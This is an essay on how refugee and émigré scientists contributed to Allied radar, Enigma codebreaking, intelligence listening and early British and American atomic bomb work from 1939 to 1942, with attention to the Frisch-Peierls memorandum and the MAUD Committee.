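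GEC's foreign help came from an ally's industry. Maurice Ponte, an engineer at a French radio company, brought over samples with oxide-coated cathodes in May 1940, in the week Germany attacked France.

That summer Britain was short of money and factories, and its government decided to share its secrets with the United States, hoping that American industry would develop and make what British industry could not. Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, led a mission that reached Washington around the start of September. Edward Bowen, a Welsh physicist who had worked on radar since 1935, brought a magnetron and showed it to American specialists on 19 September. In tests at Bell Telephone Laboratories it produced about 15 kilowatts at 10 centimetres. That was seven times the power of Bell's best valve for 40 centimetres, a much easier wavelength.

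The US Army tried microwave radar in the 1930s with the weak sources then available. It detected a ship at less than a kilometre, and by 1936 had reluctantly given up. The US had the industry and the physicists, and lacked only a powerful microwave source.

Bowen was probably as valuable to the Americans as the device he carried. When Bell's engineers X-rayed the magnetron before copying it, they found eight cavities, but the drawings that came with it showed six. Nobody in America could tell which was right, so Bowen telephoned GEC in England and learned that the firm had made a few magnetrons with different numbers of cavities, and that he had happened to bring one with eight. *Edward George Bowen 1911-1991*, by Hanbury Brown, Minnett and White, credits him with helping to start the American effort in microwave radar. Ash's point about bench skills applies to Bowen too, except that a friendly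 government had sent him on purpose, with permission to tell everything.

### The Radiation Laboratory

The American specialists who saw the magnetron concluded that it needed a laboratory of its own. The National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt had created in June 1940 to organise civilian research on weapons, could not run one itself, so it gave a contract to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The committee approved the first $455,000 on 25 October, about five weeks after Bowen's demonstration. The new laboratory was called the "Radiation Laboratory", a name meant to suggest harmless nuclear physics.

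About 30 physicists were at work by mid-December, many of whom had built particle accelerators and already knew how to handle high-frequency power. The laboratory eventually recruited from 69 universities. In August 1945 it had 3,897 staff, and its wartime contracts totaled $106.8 million, more than 200 times the initial sum. Industrial firms built most of what it designed. Radar sets based on its designs cost about $1.35 billion, nearly half of all American wartime spending on radar.

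Americans ran the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. Lee DuBridge, its director, came from the University of Rochester. Isidor Rabi, who headed research, was a Jewish physicist born in Austria-Hungary, but his parents had brought him to New York as a small child, decades before Hitler took power. Samuel Goudsmit, another member, had moved from the Netherlands in 1927 for an academic job. Counting the laboratory's foreign-born physicists would therefore greatly overstate the number of refugees.

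### What émigrés did in radar

Hans Bethe was probably the most eminent émigré to work at the Radiation Laboratory. He had come to Cornell University in 1935. In 1940, while still a German citizen, he worked out a theory of how shells penetrate armour, on his own initiative and without secret data. The army classified the paper, and Bethe was then not allowed to read it. He became an American citizen in March 1941 and received clearance that December. At MIT he calculated how microwaves leak through a small hole in a metal wall, and used the result to design a coupler that engineers still use to sample the power travelling in one direction along a metal pipe. But he arrived when the laboratory was more than a year old and left in 1943 for Los Alamos, where his work mattered much more.

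Felix Bloch, a Jewish physicist from Switzerland, also worked on radar in the United States. He gave up his post in Leipzig in 1933 and went to Stanford the next year. He was never an enemy alien, because he was a Swiss citizen and, from 1939, an American one. After a short time at Los Alamos, he joined the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which worked on ways to jam or deceive enemy radar. Bloch later said that he had learned modern electronics there, and he used it after the war to detect the magnetism of atomic nuclei, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 1952. His science may have gained more from American technology than it contributed.

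Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, both from Vienna, worked on naval radar in Britain. Bondi had left in 1937 to study mathematics at Cambridge, a year before Germany annexed Austria and made it impossible for him to go back. Gold's family had left Berlin in 1933. Both were students at Cambridge in 1940 when the British authorities interned them and shipped them to Canada. They became friends in the camps. In 1942 they joined a theoretical group at the Admiralty's radar establishment under Fred Hoyle, a British physicist in his twenties.

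Cyril Domb, who joined the group in July 1941 as a new Cambridge graduate, recalls in *Fred Hoyle and Naval Radar 1941–5* (2003) that the electrical engineers in charge did not know what to do with theorists and rather despised them. They tried to teach him to solder and then sent him to share a hut with Hoyle. The group still made three useful contributions, which Domb credits to Hoyle. It found a way to estimate an aircraft's height from metre-wave radar, explained why centimetre waves sometimes travelled much further than expected, and studied how to pick out aircraft through clouds of metal foil dropped to confuse the radar.

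Domb's account also suggests a reason besides security for the small number of émigrés. Many of the best-known refugee physicists were theorists, and early radar was mainly an engineering problem. Bondi and Gold were students who had learned most of their physics and mathematics in Cambridge, so whatever they contributed, they had not brought it from Germany or Austria.

Oscar Buneman worked more directly on the core technology. He had grown up in Hamburg, gone to prison for distributing anti-Nazi leaflets, and moved to Manchester in the mid-1930s to study with the physicist Douglas Hartree. After a period of internment he joined Hartree's group, which was calculating how electrons behave inside a magnetron. Nobody had understood this properly when Randall and Boot built theirs. Buneman and Hartree found the lowest voltage, for a given magnetic field, at which the circling electrons keep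 in step with the wave travelling round the cavities and can transfer energy to it. Textbooks call this the Buneman–Hartree condition. It helped designers improve the magnetron, which already worked.

Rudolf Kompfner's case is the most unusual, and he only just counts as an émigré scientist. He was a Viennese architect who moved to London in 1934, four years before Germany annexed Austria, partly because of antisemitism in Vienna. He designed buildings and studied physics and radio in his spare time. He was interned for about six months in 1940, after which the Admiralty gave him a job in Oliphant's department at Birmingham, which had excluded Frisch and Peierls from its radar work a year or so earlier.

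There he invented the travelling-wave tube, which amplifies microwaves. A radio wave runs along a coil of wire while a beam of electrons passes down the middle. The wave follows every turn of the coil, so it advances along the tube at only a fraction of the speed of light, slowly enough for the electrons to keep pace and give up energy to it. Kompfner had one working in 1943, too late to make much difference to wartime radar, but communications satellites later relied on the invention.

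These cases do not support the claim that émigrés were central. British physicists invented the magnetron, a British firm made it practical with some French help, a British mission took it to America, and Americans ran the laboratory that developed it. The émigrés joined between 1941 and 1943, once the rules had eased or they had changed citizenship, and improved a technology that was already in production. It is hard to think of a major wartime radar set that would not have existed without them. Britain might have benefited more from them by letting them work on radar earlier, but Frisch and Peierls would then presumably have spent the early months of 1940 on radar instead of the atomic bomb.

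### The Polish mathematicians and Enigma

The foreigners who contributed most to codebreaking did so before the war, in their own country. Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, young mathematicians from Poznań, worked for the Polish army's Cipher Bureau. At the end of 1932 Rejewski deduced the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine without having seen one. He had some help from French intelligence, which had bought instructions and old settings from a German official.

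Rejewski exploited a mistake in how the Germans used the machine. Each morning every operator turned the wheels to the same starting position, taken from a secret list. For each message the operator then chose three letters, typed them twice, and sent the six letters that came out. He then reset the wheels to his three letters and enciphered the message. The repetition was supposed to guard against transmission errors, but it also meant that in each message that day, the first and fourth letters encoded the same letter.

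Enigma swapped letters in pairs at each position, so that if A became K then K became A. If *P* is the set of swaps at the first position and *Q* is the set at the fourth, then an operator's unknown letter *x* was sent as *P*(*x*) in the first position and *Q*(*x*) in the fourth. Applying *P* again turns the first letter back into *x*, so the fourth letter always equals *Q*(*P*(first letter)). With about 80 messages, Rejewski could work out this combined rule for the whole alphabet without knowing *P*, *Q* or any *x*.

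Such a rule breaks the alphabet up into closed loops, for example from D to V, V to P and P back to D. Rejewski proved that the loops always come in pairs of equal length. The plugboard, which swapped letters at the front of the machine, accounted for most of Enigma's possible settings. Rejewski saw that it changed which letters were in a loop but not the loops' lengths. Those depended only on the order of the three wheels and their starting position. There are 6 possible orders and 26 × 26 × 26 positions, which makes 105,456 combinations. The Poles spent more than a year listing the loop lengths for all of them, and could then look up a day's wheel setting within minutes.

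The Germans changed the procedure in September 1938. The Poles responded with Zygalski's perforated sheets and an electromechanical machine called the *bomba*, which tried wheel positions automatically. That December the Germans gave operators five wheels to choose from instead of three, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60. The Poles worked out the wiring of the new wheels, but they lost the capability to use this knowledge because they could not afford the tenfold increase in machines and sheets they now needed.

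So on 25 and 26 July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, the Polish codebreakers met their British and French counterparts in the woods at Pyry, near Warsaw, explained their methods and promised each ally a copy of the Enigma machine. The senior British codebreaker, Dilly Knox, had made progress on Enigma but was stuck on how the keyboard connected to the wheels. Rejewski had guessed years earlier that the Germans had wired the keys in alphabetical order.

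Bletchley Park, the country house where the British government had moved its codebreakers, had the resources to use all this. Its staff had punched the full set of perforated sheets by January 1940 and sent a copy to the Poles, who had escaped to France. The Poles used it that month to make the first wartime break into Enigma. Alan Turing designed a more powerful machine, the *bombe*, which tested a guessed piece of the message and so did not depend on the repeated letters. A British manufacturer of office machinery built about 200 of them during the war. Photiadou quotes a verdict that without the Poles the intelligence from Bletchley "would never have existed". That may be too strong, given how close Knox was and how different Turing's method was, but the Poles saved the British many months.

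Rejewski and his colleagues did their major work as employees of the Polish state, and the Polish government gave that work to its allies, so none of this is a case of émigré science.

Britain hardly used the Polish codebreakers Rejewski, Różycki and Zygalski once they had become refugees. After the fall of France, the three worked secretly in the unoccupied south for a French intelligence officer. Różycki drowned in January 1942 when his ship sank in the Mediterranean. Rejewski and Zygalski crossed into Spain a year later, spent months in Spanish prisons and reached Britain in the summer of 1943. They joined a Polish army unit near Hemel Hempstead, about 25 miles from Bletchley Park, and worked on simpler German ciphers that did not use a machine. Nobody invited them to work on Enigma again or told them what their earlier work had led to. Zygalski stayed in Britain and taught mathematics.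 Rejewski went home to Poland in 1946, worked as an office clerk, and said nothing in public about Enigma for more than twenty years.

### German-born staff at Bletchley Park

*Breaking the codes* (Sugarman, 2005), a study of Bletchley's Jewish staff, estimates that Bletchley employed 7,000 to 8,000 people over the course of the war. At first it recruited mainly through personal contacts at Oxford and Cambridge, which effectively shut out most recent arrivals before anyone asked about their nationality. Most of the people Sugarman profiles grew up in Britain, often as the children of earlier immigrants from eastern Europe.

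A few of the codebreakers were German-born. The best known, Rolf Noskwith, came from a Jewish family in Chemnitz. His parents moved to England in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, when he was about thirteen, so he was not a refugee from the Nazi government in the strict sense. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined the naval Enigma section in June 1941, after an earlier rejection that was probably related to his birthplace. Some naval messages were for officers only and were enciphered twice. Noskwith correctly guessed that one of them began with the German term for a recognition flare, which made it possible to read that whole class of messages.

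Walter Ettinghausen, who led a team of translators in the naval section, was born in Munich but had come to Britain as a child, long before 1933. Sugarman also lists Peter Benenson, who later founded Amnesty International, as born in Germany, although other biographies say he was born in London.

Noskwith was a talented codebreaker, and the section would have been weaker without him. But he was one of a large group of British mathematicians, many of whom had trained in the same place. Bletchley employed almost none of the mathematicians whom German universities had dismissed. The idea that refugees from Germany broke Enigma seems to come from lumping together the Poles, the Jewish staff and the few people born in Germany.

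### Listeners and translators

Refugees were far more important in intelligence work that depended on understanding spoken German. The BBC's monitoring service employed many of them to listen to and translate enemy radio broadcasts. One was the art historian Ernst Gombrich, who had moved from Vienna to London in 1936. On 1 May 1945 he heard German radio say that an important bulletin would follow and then play a slow movement that Anton Bruckner had written in memory of Wagner. He guessed that Hitler was dead, and his colleagues alerted the government before German radio announced the death.

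Other refugees eavesdropped on captured German officers, whom British intelligence kept in comfortable country houses such as Trent Park, north of London, with microphones hidden in the rooms. The first listeners were mostly British people who spoke good German, but they struggled with dialect and slang as the number of prisoners grew. The army then recruited about a hundred German and Austrian refugees, many of them from the Pioneer Corps, which until 1943 was almost the only part of the army open to enemy aliens. One of them, Fritz Lustig from Berlin, had been playing the cello in a Pioneer Corps orchestra. They worked in shifts, listening through headphones and recording whenever the talk turned to something of military value.

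Few of the refugees here were scientists, but they contributed their native German, which Britain could not easily supply. In March 1943 the microphones picked up a captured general, Wilhelm von Thoma, telling another about huge rockets he had heard about on a visit to a test site. The recording helped convince British intelligence that Germany's long-range rocket was real.

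## How refugee physicists put the atomic bomb on the Allied agenda, 1939 to 1941

Refugees started the official work on an atomic bomb in both Britain and the United States, though they had little to do with British radar or codebreaking. Uranium research was not yet secret in 1939, so they could work on it and publish the results.

The refugees Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had already explained fission. At the end of 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy. Hahn wrote about it to Meitner, his former colleague, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent who had fled to Sweden that summer. She and Frisch, her nephew, who was visiting for Christmas, worked out that the nucleus had split in two. Frisch went back to Copenhagen and set up the first experiment designed to demonstrate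 fission, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

### Szilard and Einstein's letter

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, then a guest at Columbia University in New York, showed with Walter Zinn that uranium gives off fast neutrons when it splits, which meant that a chain reaction was possible in principle. Szilard feared that German physicists would draw the same conclusion, and he wanted the American government to act first.

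Szilard doubted that he had the political connections to get the U.S. government's attention, according to EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, so he went to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, whom he had known in Germany. Einstein first wrote to an acquaintance, the Belgian ambassador, whose country's colony in the Congo had some of the world's largest supplies of uranium, but nothing came of the letter. Szilard was then introduced to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt personally, and drafted a letter for Einstein to sign.

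In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, dated 2 August, Einstein (1939) reported that work by Enrico Fermi and Szilard might soon make uranium an important source of energy. He added that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, although they might be too heavy to carry by air and have to travel by ship. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he also wrote that the United States had no good uranium ore of its own, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it now controlled. He said that the research needed money and that the president should appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists.

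Sachs insisted on reading the material aloud to Roosevelt because he thought public figures saw too much print to take in any more. The outbreak of war kept him from getting an appointment in August or September, and Szilard became so impatient that he considered finding another messenger, according to the Nuclear Museum. Sachs finally saw the president on 11 October.

Eight days later, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the army and navy to investigate (Roosevelt, 1939). The board became the Uranium Committee. It gave the physicists $6,000, and full-scale work on a bomb began only two years later, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

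Einstein's letter led to the creation of a committee from which the Manhattan Project, the American-led project that built the first atomic bombs, eventually grew. Many accounts credit the letter with launching the project, but that is true only in this sense. The United States was at peace, and the letter asked for rather little. It didn't say how much uranium a bomb would need, so Roosevelt couldn't tell whether this was a weapon for the present war or a later one. The historian Sabine Lee, in *Crucial?* (2022), describes the scientific material Sachs presented as rather indigestible.

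### Why a bomb seemed to need tons of uranium

Physicists who had considered a bomb's size expected it to be enormous. In a small lump of uranium, most neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated it at about 40 tonnes for uranium oxide.

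In September 1939 Niels Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler published a theory of fission in which the rare isotope uranium-235 accounted for most of the fissions seen in ordinary uranium. The common isotope, uranium-238, mostly slows neutrons down and then absorbs them. A chain reaction in natural uranium therefore needs an added material that slows the neutrons quickly, before the uranium-238 can absorb them. But a reaction that depends on slow neutrons is no use as a bomb, because the uranium heats up and flies apart before much of it has split.

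British experiments seemed to confirm that uranium could not be used to make a weapon. George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, tried and failed to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium, and by February 1940 he had decided that the work was not worth continuing. Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on air defence, had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1.

Rudolf Peierls had meanwhile improved on Perrin's mathematics. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview* (1979), he recalled wondering whether it was safe to publish the result. Frisch assured him that Bohr and Wheeler's paper had ruled out a fast chain reaction, so he published it. His formula for the critical mass appeared without numerical values in the autumn of 1939, in a Cambridge journal that anyone in Germany with a good library could have read.

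### The question about pure uranium-235

Frisch was trying to separate small amounts of uranium isotopes in Birmingham, but the work was slow because the radar project had priority for the equipment. Around February 1940 he asked Peierls what would happen if somebody had a large piece of pure uranium-235.

Peierls said later that this had seemed like science fiction. Isotope separation meant laboratories proudly producing thousandths or millionths of a gram, usually of elements that were easier to handle. But he had the formula, and Bohr and Wheeler's theory suggested what numbers to use. In the technical part of *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the two men arrived at a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres, about that of a golf ball. They took the density of uranium metal to be 15 grams per cubic centimetre. The mass of such a sphere is

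(4/3) × π × (2.1 cm)³ × 15 g/cm³ ≈ 38.8 cm³ × 15 g/cm³ ≈ 580 g

which they rounded to 600 grams. Peierls would have guessed tons.

The modern figure for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the error to one value in their calculation of the radius, the likelihood that a fast neutron would split a uranium-235 nucleus in its path. Physicists express this likelihood as the size of a target, and nobody had measured it directly for uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls assumed a target more than eight times too large, apparently because a laboratory in Paris had published a figure of about that size. But the Paris figure was for natural uranium and covered every kind of collision, including those in which the neutron bounces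 off. If the assumed target is too large, neutrons appear to hit a nucleus sooner, and a smaller sphere appears to be enough.

The true sphere is about four times as wide as theirs. It is not eight times as wide, partly because they had also ignored the bouncing, which keeps some neutrons inside for longer. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the true sphere has about 64 times the volume. Uranium metal is also denser than they thought, at about 19 grams per cubic centimetre rather than 15, so the true mass is roughly 80 times theirs (64 × 19/15).

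Frisch and Peierls could perhaps have made a better estimate in 1940. Merle Tuve, a physicist in Washington, had measured how often fairly fast neutrons split uranium, and his result was much lower than the figure they used. Bohr and Wheeler had published it in the paper that Frisch and Peierls relied on, and Mark Chadwick finds it strange that they missed it. J. M. Pearson, in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024), defends their choice as reasonable at the time. Frisch said in 1967 that he had used a "vastly optimistic" figure, but that may be hindsight. In 1940 the two men wrote that they were fairly confident of the size, but warned that it rested on unconfirmed theory.

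The conclusion survived because the decision depended on whether a bomb needed kilograms or tons of uranium-235. An aircraft could carry 46 kilograms as easily as 600 grams, and a large factory might produce either amount during a war. James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, remembered Tuve's measurement and saw that 600 grams must be too low. He suspected that Tuve's value was also too low, so he started a programme of measurements at Liverpool with Frisch's help. By the summer of 1941 the British estimate had risen to about 10 kilograms, and the scientists were more convinced than before that a bomb would work.

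Frisch and Peierls's underestimate of the uranium needed for a bomb may still have helped at the start. They told the government that separating enough uranium would take several months in the most favourable circumstances. They could hardly have written that if they had known they needed eighty times as much.

### What the memorandum told the government

Peierls typed the memorandum himself and made one carbon copy. He and Frisch wrote a technical part and a shorter one for non-physicists, which explained why officials should care. They compared the bomb's energy to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite and expected the blast to destroy the centre of a big city. They thought it would be "practically irresistible" as a weapon. But wind would spread the radioactive material, so the bomb would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

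They argued for building the bomb anyway because German scientists might already be working on one, since all the relevant theory was in print. No shelter would protect people against such a bomb, so the best reply was to be able to threaten Germany with one. But if nobody in Germany had yet thought of separating the isotopes, even a rumour could give a German scientist the idea, so the government had to keep the report secret.

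They also suggested that British intelligence find out by watching the Czechoslovak uranium mines and asking about the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich professor who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes. People who had trained in Germany were probably quicker to see that he was the man to look for, though a British physicist could also have known his papers.

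The memorandum was weakest on production. Frisch and Peierls had worked out in a few weeks that a bomb was possible, but they admitted that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, and said only that it was "certainly not prohibitive". Peierls later recalled that they had agreed the bomb would be worth having even if the separation plant cost as much as a battleship. The American plants eventually cost far more.

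### Enemy alien and almost-citizen

Both men were enemy aliens when war broke out, and accounts of the memorandum usually describe them that way, but their positions differed by the following spring.

Frisch remained an enemy alien throughout this period. He had to obey the curfew described in AJR Refugee Voices' *Wartime in Britain* and needed special permission to visit another university.

The Home Office approved Peierls's naturalisation in February 1940, but the formalities took until 27 March, the date given in both the London Gazette (1940) and the certificate catalogued in the Bodleian Libraries' *Birmingham* file. He and Frisch finished the memorandum in March, so he was probably still a German citizen, with British citizenship promised, while they were writing it. He was lucky with the timing, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *4,000 ‘enemy Aliens’ to Get British Citizenship* (1940)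 reported on 8 April that the Home Office would go on naturalising enemy aliens who had applied before the war, but expected these cases to move slowly.

Even so, officials who had kept both men out of radar work also excluded them from the committee the government set up to consider their idea.

### From Birmingham to the MAUD Committee

Neither man knew anyone in government well enough to approach, so they gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department. Oliphant sent it to Tizard, who chaired the committee on the scientific survey of air warfare, and Tizard passed it to Thomson. According to Peierls, Thomson's uranium committee had just concluded that the subject would yield nothing useful in wartime and was about to disband.

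The memorandum changed Thomson's mind. He chaired a new committee, which first met on 10 April 1940 in the Royal Society's rooms in London. Its original members were Thomson, James Chadwick, Oliphant, John Cockcroft and Philip Moon, all physicists in British posts. They also had reason to hurry because a French intelligence officer, Jacques Allier, had told them that Germany was trying to buy heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

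The name "MAUD Committee" came from a misunderstanding. On 9 April, the day Germany invaded Denmark, Bohr sent Frisch a telegram that ended with a message for Cockcroft and "Maud Ray Kent". The British took this for a code, perhaps an anagram about radium. Maud Ray was the Bohrs' former housekeeper, who lived in Kent.

Tizard remained doubtful and, according to Lee, told the War Cabinet that anything of real military significance was very unlikely. But Frisch and Peierls had needed him only to pass on their paper, and he had done so.

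Thomson arranged for the two men to act as consultants, as Reed describes. In September 1940 the committee added a technical subcommittee and made both of them members. Security officials objected to enemy aliens in general, but most British physicists had already gone into radar and other war work, and the committee could not do without the refugees. The Ministry of Aircraft Production, which supervised the project from June 1940, was not allowed to employ enemy aliens, but universities were, so it gave contracts to the universities, and they employed the refugees.

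At first the universities paid for the research themselves. Government funding began in September 1940, with £3,000 for Cambridge, £2,000 for Liverpool, £1,500 for Birmingham and £1,000 for Oxford. The total of £7,500, about $30,000 at the wartime exchange rate, was still small, but it was five times what the Uranium Committee had given the American physicists. The ministry spent a further £5,000 on five kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas from which the isotopes would have to be separated. No refugee could have made the gas, and the ministry ordered it from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's largest chemical firm.

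### Simon, Halban and Kowarski

The memorandum had proposed separating the isotopes by thermal diffusion, which uses the temperature difference between a hot surface and a cold one. The committee eventually rejected this method in favor of gaseous diffusion, which came largely from another émigré, Franz Simon.

Simon was an expert on very low temperatures who had left Breslau for Oxford in 1933. Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford professor of physics who had recruited him, was Churchill's scientific adviser by 1940. Simon's team included several other refugees, among them Nicholas Kurti, and studied how gases pass through fine metal gauze. Lighter molecules move slightly faster and so get through slightly more often, but in uranium hexafluoride the speeds differ by less than half of one per cent, so the gas has to pass through many barriers.

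In December 1940 Simon estimated that a full-sized plant making a kilogram of nearly pure uranium-235 a day would cover about 40 acres and need some 1,200 workers. His estimate was the most useful document since the memorandum because it replaced "certainly not prohibitive" with figures that a minister or an engineering firm could check. Simon had never built a factory, so the committee needed industry's opinion before it could rely on the figures.

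Hans von Halban, Austrian by family, and Lew Kowarski, Russian by birth, both had some Jewish ancestry and had become French citizens. They belonged to Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had published in April 1939 on the possibility of a chain reaction. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, they escaped to Britain with nearly all the world's heavy water, which Allier had earlier got out of Norway. They fled because of the invasion, not because they had been dismissed, but they count as émigré scientists because they were leaving a country about to come under German rule.

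The committee put them in Cambridge, where they tried to produce a slow chain reaction with uranium and heavy water, which promised a source of power rather than a bomb. But in December 1940 two of their Cambridge colleagues, Norman Feather and the Swiss-born Egon Bretscher, pointed out that a new element, now called plutonium, would probably be an even better explosive than uranium-235. A slow chain reaction would produce it from the common isotope, uranium-238. The committee did not pursue the idea seriously, but the Americans later did.

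Halban resented his exclusion from the main committee more than Frisch and Peierls did. In March 1941 Thomson reorganised it into a small policy committee and a larger technical one. Halban, Kowarski, Frisch, Peierls and Bretscher sat on the technical committee, and Simon sat on the policy committee. Within a year, scientists the government had thought too risky to consult made up a good part of the project.

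### The MAUD report

The MAUD Committee approved its final reports in the summer of 1941. At the start of the bomb report, the members admitted that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they now considered a uranium bomb "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". They expected it to contain about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941) includes an extract of the bomb report, which the museum dates to March, though that seems too early.

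A plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for about three bombs a month, would cost around £5 million. A new British battleship cost about £7 million, so on this estimate the comparison Frisch and Peierls had made in private was, if anything, cautious. ICI had consulted the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers and thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if nothing unforeseen went wrong. Many unforeseen problems arose, and both the cost and the date proved far too optimistic.

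The committee also reported that it was having trouble finding scientists and that the plant would need the same highly skilled labour as turbine-making, which the war effort was already using. Nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because anything less than a critical mass would not explode, so the government would have to spend most of the money before it knew whether the bomb worked.

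At the end of August 1941, Churchill approved an atomic weapons programme, code-named Tube Alloys, with encouragement from Lindemann, who had recently become Lord Cherwell. Churchill wrote that he was quite content with existing explosives but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. Lee notes that he was the first national leader to approve such a programme.

### Oliphant's American visit

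The committee had been trying to get American help for a year. Cockcroft described the British work to American physicists during the Tizard mission of autumn 1940, and two Americans, Kenneth Bainbridge and Charles Lauritsen, attended some of the committee's meetings in 1941. Yet the MAUD report noted that the Americans were still putting most of their effort into uranium as a source of power.

In early August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. He contacted Lyman Briggs, who headed the Bureau of Standards and chaired the Uranium Committee, to ask why nobody had responded to the British findings. By Oliphant's later account, Briggs had put the reports in a safe without showing them to the other members. Oliphant wrote to Thomson that Briggs had "a mild mania about this secrecy business", and attended a committee meeting to tell the members about the findings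 himself.

In late September Oliphant went to Berkeley to see Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate who was influential in Washington. He showed Lawrence the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and, through him, contacted Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oliphant made clear that he was sharing the information without official authority. Szilard said afterwards that if Congress knew the true history of the project, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

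Oliphant's visit deserves only part of the credit for the American change of course, which Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner* places earlier. Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, received a disappointing report on uranium from the National Academy of Sciences on 11 July. A few days later, he and James Conant, the president of Harvard, got a draft of the MAUD report through their own liaison office in London. They strengthened the Uranium Committee and asked the Academy for a new study, partly to check the British results. Bush, the most important official, therefore had the British conclusions before Oliphant landed. Conant later also mentioned Lawrence's own proposal to use plutonium. Oliphant probably convinced the physicists whom Bush would have to rely on, weeks or months sooner than the official channels would have.

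### The idea without its hosts

Frisch and Peierls's reasoning did not depend on rare knowledge. Peierls said later that any competent nuclear physicist would have got much the same answers, and that he and Frisch were unusual only in asking the questions. The MAUD Committee thought its line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) mentions a German army report of early 1942 that put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, a better estimate than Frisch and Peierls's.

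How far each proposal for a bomb got depended a good deal on who passed it on. Frisch and Peierls had a head of department who understood the physics, took their idea seriously, and could write to Tizard. The members of the resulting committee could check the calculation in their own laboratories. Szilard had a more famous backer and reached the president, but the matter then went to Briggs, who moved slowly. Fritz Lange and two colleagues at the purged institute in Kharkov sent a proposal to the Soviet government in 1940, but it led to nothing at the time.

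These cases differ in other ways. Britain was at war with Germany in 1940, while the United States and the Soviet Union were not. Frisch and Peierls also gave a specific weight of uranium for a bomb, whereas Szilard could say only that a bomb might be possible. Even with good connections, a paper that still put the weight at 40 tonnes would have had little influence.

If Oliphant had not passed on the memorandum, Thomson's committee would probably have disbanded that spring. James Chadwick, however, was already working on the problem at Liverpool with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whom the war had stranded there. Their calculations were inconclusive, but Chadwick knew Tuve's measurements and would very likely have reached the same conclusion as the memorandum. That might have taken several months, perhaps a year, and the American decision would presumably have come later too. The first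 atomic bomb was ready in July 1945, a month before Japan surrendered.

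## How the United States turned the idea into a bomb, 1941 to 1945

In the autumn of 1941, scientists in Britain were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build an atomic bomb. Four years later the United States had exploded three, and Britain had not started on a full-sized plant. Both countries could draw on much of the same expertise, because the MAUD Committee had given the Americans its results and many of its scientists, including refugees, later crossed the Atlantic. The different outcomes are therefore the best evidence in this history of what a host power adds, although the comparison is imperfect because the United States also had many able American physicists and émigrés who had never worked in Britain.

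### Tube Alloys

The British government set up the Directorate of Tube Alloys to continue the MAUD Committee's work, and recruited Wallace Akers from ICI to run it. Sir John Anderson, who had ordered mass internment as Home Secretary in May 1940, was now the minister responsible for a project that relied heavily on refugees. The government's scientific advisers recommended building a pilot plant for isotope separation in Britain and a full-scale plant in Canada, according to the Nuclear Museum.

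A shortage of workers and materials probably did more than a shortage of money to keep Britain from building a full-scale plant. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, told American war leaders that the British would not build one even if their small test plant worked, because they were "short of men and materials" and now relied on the United States for the full-scale effort. Nearly all of British industry was on war work by then, so anyone who built or ran a separation plant would have had to leave an aircraft factory or a shipyard to work on a weapon that might not be ready before the war ended.

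Bush's second reason suggests that Britain might have tried harder if the Americans had shown no interest. British officials did study an independent programme in early 1943, when the Americans were refusing them information. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) reports that they concluded it could not produce results in time to affect the war in Europe. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but it lacked the capability to build one during the war.

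### A lead that lasted about a year

On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill took two months to answer, and then said only that he was considering the matter. He had long been reluctant to give the Americans secrets without getting something definite in return. Lee counts the delay among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the United States. That seems fair, although a partnership agreed in 1941 might not have survived the American army's takeover of the project a year later.

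The Americans did not wait for him. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in November that a bomb was feasible, Roosevelt ordered an all-out development programme, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. On 9 March 1942 Bush wrote to Roosevelt that he had speeded up the work in every way possible (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence" (Roosevelt's memo to Bush). British scientists who visited early that year found that the Americans were already ahead.

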